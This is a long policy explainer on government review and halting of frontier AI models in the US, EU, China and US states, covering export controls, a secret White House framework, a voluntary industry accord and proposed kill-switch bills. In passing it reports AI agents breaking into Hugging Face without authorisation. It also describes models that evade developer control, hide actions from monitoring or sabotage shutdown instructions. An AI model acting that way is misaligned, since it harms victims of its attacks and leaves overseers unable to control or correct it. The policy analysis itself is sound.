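Altman had a reason to be polite, since OpenAI would soon need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. But OpenAI has also supported government testing when it could have stayed quiet. It urged the administration to preserve the power of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and asked policymakers to give the centre more money. Altman's approval of the testing is therefore probably sincere, though it is weaker evidence that OpenAI felt free to refuse.

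Critics disagree about what went wrong. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained to Axios of "far too much confusion" in the vetting process. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, thought the administration was now doing the right thing, but blamed the scramble on the United States having passed no basic technology laws for years. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute pointed to a shortage of expertise, noting that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. Sacks had worried that overzealous testing could slow companies down, whoever ran it.

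A person familiar with the dispute over Fable 5 told Axios that the government might never have used export controls if companies and officials had already agreed on how to rate the severity of a jailbreak. That seems plausible, because much of the June dispute was about whether Amazon's finding was serious.

### A framework that few people can read

On Tuesday 4 August, leading AI companies met officials at the White House to discuss the finished framework, which the administration didn't publish. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the details would go only to the companies taking part, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI developers were unhappy about this.

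A small developer that can't read the framework may not know whether its model is close to the threshold, so it can't tell whether to allow an extra month before launch. Its largest competitors know the rules and may have helped write them, since section 3(b) directed officials to design the framework with developers.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and remained so in mid-October. By then, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. He listed several things outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could directly affect safety, because Britain's AI safety institute also tests American models and can't find flaws in those it can't access.

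### Who tests the models?

CAISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company to evaluate their models before and after public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). White House officials told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished the executive order.

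In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes this partly as a dispute over responsibilities. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The outcome also matters to outsiders because a civilian centre can share its findings with researchers and the public, which security agencies are much less likely to do.

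Officials finished the framework in August, but the centre still wasn't publishing in November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent leader. In April the White House had forced out a director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his arrival. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

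The centre also has a very small budget. AP put it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Axios put it at $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the centre needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI plan. By comparison, Anthropic committed $100 million to Project Glasswing.

In October, a White House official told The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. There they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. But in November, AP cited two former government officials who said that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

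Cairncross and Kratsios run the two offices whose talks with OpenAI led to GPT-5.6's restricted launch. Under the October plan, the people who negotiate with a company about a release would also supervise some of the people who judge whether its model is dangerous. Critics told AP that officials might alter or play down inconvenient findings to please the industry. The plan could also let officials exaggerate a danger to punish a company.

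There is a reasonable case for the move. The White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and test results can't inform a release decision if decision-makers get them after the launch. Some people told AP that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Testers who work closely with officials can keep some independence by publishing their findings, because outsiders will notice when officials ignore them. But CAISI stopped publishing before the White House drew it closer, so it no longer has that protection.

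Even well-funded testers would have trouble evaluating AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told AP that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. The executive order's benchmark is also limited because it measures how well a model can hack but not whether it will hack without permission, which was the problem in the summer's incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere.

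### The White House Accord

The administration addressed unauthorised behaviour in a separate agreement. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The companies promised to adopt robust internal controls, bring in an independent external auditor to check them, and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The same day, the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

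The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Some of the companies had already taken or promised several of its steps. The signatories left open the possibility of making the steps law later. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

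The steps also don't include government review before release, so a company could follow all of them and still launch a model that no official had tested.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" and announce how they will introduce controls that monitor their models' alignment and prevent the models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". They committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

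These dates make the Accord easier to check, since it should be clear whether a company has an auditor on January 1. The quality of the first review is less certain, because the standards are due on the last day by which the board committees are supposed to meet. A committee might therefore have to judge compliance with rules that had only just taken effect.

Listed companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, but a public regulator inspects those auditors and investors can read their conclusions. In November, AP reported that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the AI companies' compliance. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights organisation, wondered what role government testing would play if the largest companies were meant to set up their own evaluations or hire outside evaluators.

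The White House also said that officials and companies had repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be right, but CAISSI no longer publishes its work, so outsiders have little official evidence to check it against.

### What would it cost to refuse?

A request is voluntary only if a company can refuse it without serious consequences. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and the export controls followed. Anthropic disputes much of the government's account, but other companies could still conclude that refusing is risky.

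Officials have since encouraged that conclusion. Kessler, at the Commerce Department, and Michael, at the Pentagon, have suggested that the government could again use export controls on companies that don't cooperate. In the autumn, Trump gave Michael a place on his new Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

The threat of an export order can persuade a developer to take part in a review even if the order is unlikely. Suppose a new model earns $10 million a day, a government review would delay its launch by 30 days, and an export order would take it off the market for 90 days. The review would cost the developer $300 million and the order would cost it $900 million, so the developer should take part if refusing carries more than a one-in-three chance of an order. But a developer can often let officials test a model while it finishes its own safeguards.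 If that reduces the delay to five days, the review costs only $50 million, and a risk of about 6% is enough to justify taking part.

Cooperating with the government doesn't protect a company from later intervention, contrary to what this calculation assumes. The government's reviews of foreign investment offer much better protection. A company that sells itself to a foreign buyer can usually choose whether to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, and the President can undo a dangerous deal if nobody notified the committee. But once the committee has reviewed and cleared a deal, the government normally can't reopen it. AI developers get no such assurance. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before launch and still received the export-control letter three days after launch.

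### Rules, reasons and appeals

A company deciding whether to take part would want to know what officials are looking for. The executive order is public, but the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished. Participating companies know more than others, which helps them plan, but even they may not know how officials choose between two possible customers, because no published rule covers that choice.

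Developers probably hear some reasons in private. Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily in June, and the executive order lets the government share its test results. But Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the danger, and the order doesn't require officials to explain a decision in writing. If a regional bank asked to join the GPT-5.6 preview and officials turned it down, OpenAI could tell the bank that the decision was the government's, and the White House could reply that OpenAI's participation was voluntary. The bank would have no obvious way to find out why it was turned down.

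A developer also can't sue officials for keeping a model longer than 30 days, because section 5(c) of the executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Presidents routinely include this clause in their orders. A developer could still sue over a formal export-control order, as Anthropic's customer Legion did over the June order. An informal request is harder to challenge because courts usually review only final agency decisions, and there may be no such decision if the developer agrees to the request.

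### The case for informality

Officials have good reasons to avoid a slow, public process. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used email server, the server's maker needs time to repair it. Attackers could learn where to look from a published explanation of why the government wanted a delay. Developers could also train their models on the questions in a public benchmark, and the scores would then mean little.

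Informal talks can also be quick. OpenAI told its staff about GPT-5.6's restricted preview in late June and announced the wide release in July. New regulations usually take many months, so officials who had to write them first would probably still have been consulting the industry when the model launched. Companies may also admit more about a model's faults in a private conversation than in a document that rivals and journalists can read.

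These are strong arguments for keeping vulnerabilities and test questions secret, at least until someone repairs the flaws, but they don't justify hiding the government's review procedure. Officials could publish how long a review may last and who makes the final decision without helping hackers.

The government already does something like this with security clearances. It publishes its guidelines for granting them, even though the evidence about a particular person often isn't public. Someone who loses a clearance is normally entitled to a written explanation, as far as national security allows, and can ask for a review. The process shows that officials can give reasons and hear appeals while protecting classified information, though it isn't always fair or fast.

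Officials can also put urgent requests in writing. An official who wants a week's delay could send a short confidential letter that describes the flaw and gives the request's expiry date. This would take perhaps an hour longer than a phone call, and a judge would have a written record to review if the company later complained.

### Is it licensing?

A developer could ignore the August framework without breaking the law, which it could not do with a licensing rule, and no official appears to have formally vetoed a wide release under the framework. The term "de facto licensing" therefore exaggerates the government's control over general release. It better describes the trusted-partner stage, where, according to Altman, OpenAI needed approval for each customer.

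Review before release is legally voluntary, but in practice it is close to compulsory for a leading developer whose model is very good at hacking. Such a developer might be better off with a licensing system, which would at least provide published standards, a deadline and a right of appeal. A small company with a weaker model can probably still ignore the process, provided it can find out that its model is below the threshold.

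## What can the European Union, China and US states do about a release?

The European Union can have a model taken off its market, a power Congress hasn't clearly given any US agency. In China, a company needs official clearance before it opens a chatbot to the public. California and New York make developers publish safety information, but neither has given officials the power to stop a dangerous launch.

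### What the EU asks of a developer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. All providers of such models must publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule.

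The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, about such a model. The Commission says the provider must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, test the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Notification is a much weaker requirement than a licence application, because the Commission can't delay a launch just by failing to reply.

Just Security complained that neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how far a company must reduce a risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta, have signed a voluntary code of practice that adds some detail. Under the code, a company decides in advance which risks it considers acceptable and releases a model only if its risks stay within those limits. This is similar to the companies' own safety policies, except that a regulator can now examine and disagree with the company's reasoning.

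### From a question to a recall

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as a series of increasingly severe steps.

Suppose a developer launches a model in France, and researchers then show that it can break into hospital networks. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, would normally start by requesting documents under *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act. If the documents didn't show whether the company had complied, or if the Office wanted to investigate a systemic risk, it could conduct its own evaluation of the model under *Article 92*, after consulting a board of member states. The Commission must give its reasons and a deadline when it requests access to the model.

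The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission request access to a model's weights, its source code and the servers that run it. Evaluators can be given as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are trying. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers in the previous 12 months. In the United States, outside evaluators get whatever access the company agrees to give them.

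After the evaluation, the Commission could use *Article 93* of the EU AI Act to request that the developer comply with certain duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that ignores the request. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may talk to the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

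Withdrawal and recall are nearly the same for a model that runs on the developer's servers. Neither would retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

Article 93 is vague about what the Commission must find before a recall. To request that a company reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". Under a literal reading, the Commission would need less evidence to recall a model than to ask for a better filter. EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, so it is more sensible to treat a recall as a last resort for when milder measures would fail. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that it could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

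### The emergency power

All of this could take months, so the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the company broke the Act, meaning that the evidence points that way before a full investigation.

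An interim ban is the closest European equivalent of the June order against Anthropic, but the Commission would have to identify a breach of the AI Act, while the Commerce Department relied on a general export statute. A company could still lose its European customers for a long time on weak evidence. Before a fine, it gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, but the regulation sets no expiry date for an interim ban and no deadline for a hearing. American mine operators are better protected, since they can demand a prompt hearing after an emergency closure.

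A developer might also argue that the Commission had no authority to create this power. The AI Act requires the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, and an emergency ban on a product is arguably neither. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only sets out how it can act quickly. No EU court appears to have ruled on this.

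The EU bans some uses of AI outright, without needing a finding about the particular product. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Breaking this ban can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. A flat ban is workable for an app with one illegal purpose, but it would be much harder to write one for a general-purpose model that helps some people repair software and others attack it.

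### Has the EU used these powers?

The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models for violations, up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

As far as is publicly known, the Commission had used only the first step by early December 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security and outside testing. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training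 data.

On 6 November, almost four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' unauthorised attacks. It was still asking how many such incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

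That is slow, but the Commission had held its powers for only three months. Christoph points out that when the Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened cases against large companies within months but fined nobody in the first year. The AI Office also has a small staff for its task. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that several civil-society groups want the office to move faster and have urged EU leaders to support evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

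Virkkunen has suggested that a company that says its system is very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, although she added that such claims may be marketing (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). If this became a rule, it would penalize honesty, because a developer that published alarming test results would lose its European sales while one that tested less or kept quiet could keep selling.

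### What if the model isn't sold in Europe?

The EU can restrict or recall a model only if it is on the EU market. The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use there as part of a commercial activity, even for free (Springlex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*). If a developer never supplies a model in the EU, the Commission has nothing to withdraw, and the Act doesn't let it force the developer to sell there.

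Mythos 5 is a less clear case, because it shares its underlying model with Fable 5. If Europeans can buy Fable 5, the Commission could argue that the underlying model is on the EU market and ask to test it without the extra safeguards. Anthropic might answer that Mythos 5 is a separate product.

Even if the Commission won that argument, its demands could conflict with US law. If it demanded a model's weights while a US export order barred the developer from giving them to foreigners, the developer would have to break one of the two laws unless one government backed down.

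In practice, the EU got access to Mythos by negotiating. In spring 2026 the only known user outside the United States was the British government's AI Security Institute, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. Commission officials travelled to San Francisco, and in June the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, said that Anthropic had offered access but that the terms weren't settled. One open question was how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reported that Anthropic had also told the Commission it needed the US government's permission.

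The June export order then barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. The Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)). On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). Selected partners had received the model three months earlier (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)).

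The Commission's new powers may have helped, since they took effect five weeks before the announcement. But Anthropic had made its offer before then, and ENISA had also received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The goodwill of the companies and Washington therefore seems to have mattered more than the AI Act.

### China checks a service before it opens

China's main rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. If a public service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Almost any general-purpose chatbot meets that description.

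This is officially a filing, but in practice it works much like a licence. Officials review the application and can test the service, and the company waits for them to accept the filing before opening the service to the public. Baidu, for example, let invited users try its chatbot Ernie Bot from March 2023, but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after receiving approval. The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024.

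Officials are mostly concerned with what the chatbot will say. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. People must check a sample of at least 1,000 of the model's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but it would be far too lenient for instructions for making a virus. China has the strictest permission rule of the jurisdictions compared here, but that rule is poor evidence that licensing would catch the dangers American officials worried about in June.

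After launch, Chinese officials can inspect a service and make the provider explain its training data and algorithms. They can suspend the service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it, and they can have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. A US law that made approval depend on political content would almost certainly be unconstitutional if a model's answers count as speech.

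The Chinese rules don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore keep a model to itself, as an American one can. The rules cover services, so they don't clearly apply to posting a model's weights for download, as DeepSeek did with R1. Someone who builds a public chatbot in China from those weights has to deal with the regulator, but a programmer who downloads them in Brazil doesn't.

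### California's attempt at a ban

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a very large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Developers wouldn't have needed permission to release a model, but the state's attorney general could have sued to stop a violation. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

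Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he mainly objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Just Security instead attributes the veto to worries about the kill switch.

The following year he signed SB 53, which has no such ban. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company can release a model that it describes as dangerous in its own report, provided it reports honestly and follows its framework.

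### Does New York's RAISE Act ban dangerous models?

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have stopped a large developer from releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted by JD Supra. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes, and on 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment containing them, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced much of the text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

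The final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not include the ban. It still prohibits a large developer from deploying a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement only has to give details such as the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The company must also pay a share of the regulator's costs. A developer could honestly meet both requirements even if its model were extremely dangerous.

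New York's law is stricter than California's in some ways. Developers get 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and fines rise to $3 million after a first violation. But the law defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so developers might not have to report a similar attack under this law.

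The law also covers some releases to trusted partners, because "deploy" includes giving a model to any outside party to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or test it. If Anthropic repeated its limited release of Mythos Preview in New York after January, it would probably have to publish a report even though the public couldn't use the model.

New York can also fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. If the framework rules out releasing a certain kind of model, the law makes that promise enforceable to some extent. But the company can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause. A $3 million fine would also do little to deter a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

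Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits to this approach. An auditor can find that a company isn't following its safety framework, but can't stop the company from releasing a model. According to CNA, Anthropic asked Newsom in October to support letting officials seek court orders against dangerous releases. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials that power.

| Law | Permission needed before release? | What must the developer disclose? | Who can stop or recall a model? | On what finding? |
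|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, but the developer must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk | Training-data summary, technical documents, serious incidents | The European Commission | A recall must be "necessary and appropriate"; an emergency ban needs urgency and a prima facie breach |
| China's 2023 Interim Measures | In practice yes, for most public chatbots | Security assessment and details of the algorithm | The Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | An unsatisfactory filing, or a serious or uncorrected violation |
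| California SB 53 | No | Safety framework, model reports, critical incidents | Nobody under this law | None; fines only |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, but large developers must file a statement of ownership and contacts | Safety framework, model reports, critical incidents | Nobody on safety grounds | None; fines for breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
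| Illinois SB 315 | No | Safety information, with independent audits | Nobody under this law | None |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | No | Safety plan and audits | A court, at the attorney general's request | Unreasonable risk of critical harm |

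## What rules have been proposed for blocking a dangerous model?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced two bills that would let officials halt a frontier model, and several other drafts were circulating. Most of the proposals accept that government needs some emergency power, but they differ on who should hold it and whether officials may use it before anybody gets hurt.

### From a discussion draft to the FRONTIER Act

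On 4 June, eight days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support it. The draft would have required large developers to write and carry out risk plans before releasing new models. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

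The safety provisions became a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the two introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give help that isn't publicly available with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon; commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control.

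The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this means the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A court might well require the harm to be near too, since the power would otherwise cover almost any capable model with weak safeguards.

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgement. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why there isn't time. The order lapses after 45 days at most. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary or an officer he chooses runs the hearing, so he is reviewing his own order.

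To issue a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding and state its factual basis. The order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it if he makes a new finding each time. Once the order is final, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Courts can't review a provisional order before then, though they can hear a claim that the Act itself is unconstitutional. A company that thinks a particular order is political retaliation, as Anthropic successfully argued before Judge Lin, might therefore have to wait weeks for a judge to review it.

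In exchange, the FRONTIER Act would stop any official, including the President, from using another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent a repeat of June. Lutnick's letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a future Secretary could claim that this is a different reason from an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask a judge to decide whether it was the real reason for the restriction.

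ARI, an advocacy group, objects that the bill still lets the developer of a dangerous model make the first decision about whether to release it, even though the developer has a strong incentive to go ahead. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, supports the bill but wants officials to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

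Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a different bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users of their systems or shut the systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so in an emergency.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a press release, describes the bill as giving power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred outside testing. One type is unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The other types require no damage. They include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions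 from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

This trigger is sensible for a system that is already acting against its developer's wishes, but poor for a model that criminals are about to misuse. Officials relying on the ten-death threshold would have to wait until ten people had died, although that threshold is lower than the FRONTIER Act's 50.

The Kill Switch Act also sets no expiry date for an order. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Disobeying the order can cost up to $20 million a day.

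The bill covers only systems that a company makes available to others, so it would probably not apply to a model used only inside the company, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face.

### What Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic has proposed different rules to different audiences. In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed their tests. In October, the press learned that Anthropic had privately given members of Congress a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

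Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency would be allowed to suspend one.

On 15 October, the day before the draft became public, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that officials should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a "serious risk", a much looser standard. The draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It might still let California seek court orders, but a state that couldn't require outside evaluations would have trouble collecting the evidence to support them.

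Amodei's essay of 30 November went further than either. According to the summary in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he wanted risk assessments before each new training run, a regulator that could ban releases, and federal rules that states could exceed. He also proposed a legal limit on how quickly companies use AI to improve AI. A company couldn't use a significantly more powerful model to help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days.

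Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained part of the difference in a reply that Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like to see in law, and that the ideas about pace were too new. He also promised to revise the provisions on state law.

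### Narrower powers, or none

A bipartisan group of senators debated another proposal in September. It would have let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The News International reported that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, which may be the same proposal.

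The Atlantic Council's proposal would require more evidence before a shutdown. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict a model only after CAISI, the department's testing centre, had made a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". That standard seems to rule out acting on a threat alone. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence.

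Others see any power to block a model as a step towards licensing. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* called the June order "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious". It warned that companies wanting a more predictable process might get one in which the government must approve every new model. Someone who holds this view can add that hacking is already a crime and that victims can sue.

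None of the proposals formally requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. But a company whose model could be blocked on launch day would probably ask officials first, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, so it is reasonable to worry that a power to block models would become a permission requirement in practice. That is a better reason to limit the power strictly than to reject it, because courts can punish a hacker only after an attack.

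President Trump objects for a different reason. He wrote in September that AI's only necessary guardrail is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. His administration had halted two models three months earlier, so he seems to object more to rules for halting models than to the government halting them.

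| Proposal | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides | Speed and duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Preliminary judgement, then a written finding | Secretary of Commerce | Immediate; up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Department hearing, then the D.C. district court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already occurred | Secretary's determination | Secretary of Homeland Security | Immediate; no expiry date | Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit |
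| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk above 50 casualties or $1 billion | Independent evaluator's assessment | D.C. district judge, at Commerce's request | Depends on the judge | Ordinary appeal |
| Senate proposal | A model officials consider unsafe | Not made public | Federal government | Not made public | Federal court |
| Amodei, November | A model too dangerous to release, or lacking matching safeguards | Testing by government or licensed evaluators | A regulator | Left to legislation | Left to legislation |
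| Atlantic Council | Broad, ongoing harm | CAISI's written finding | Commerce Department | 30 days, renewable with new evidence | Notice to Congress; an appeal process |

### Should officials have to go to court first?

The best argument for letting an agency act first is speed. A Secretary who learns of a serious flaw can halt the model within hours, using classified intelligence and technical staff that a judge doesn't have. Under Hodel, a prompt hearing after the order can be enough when property is at stake.

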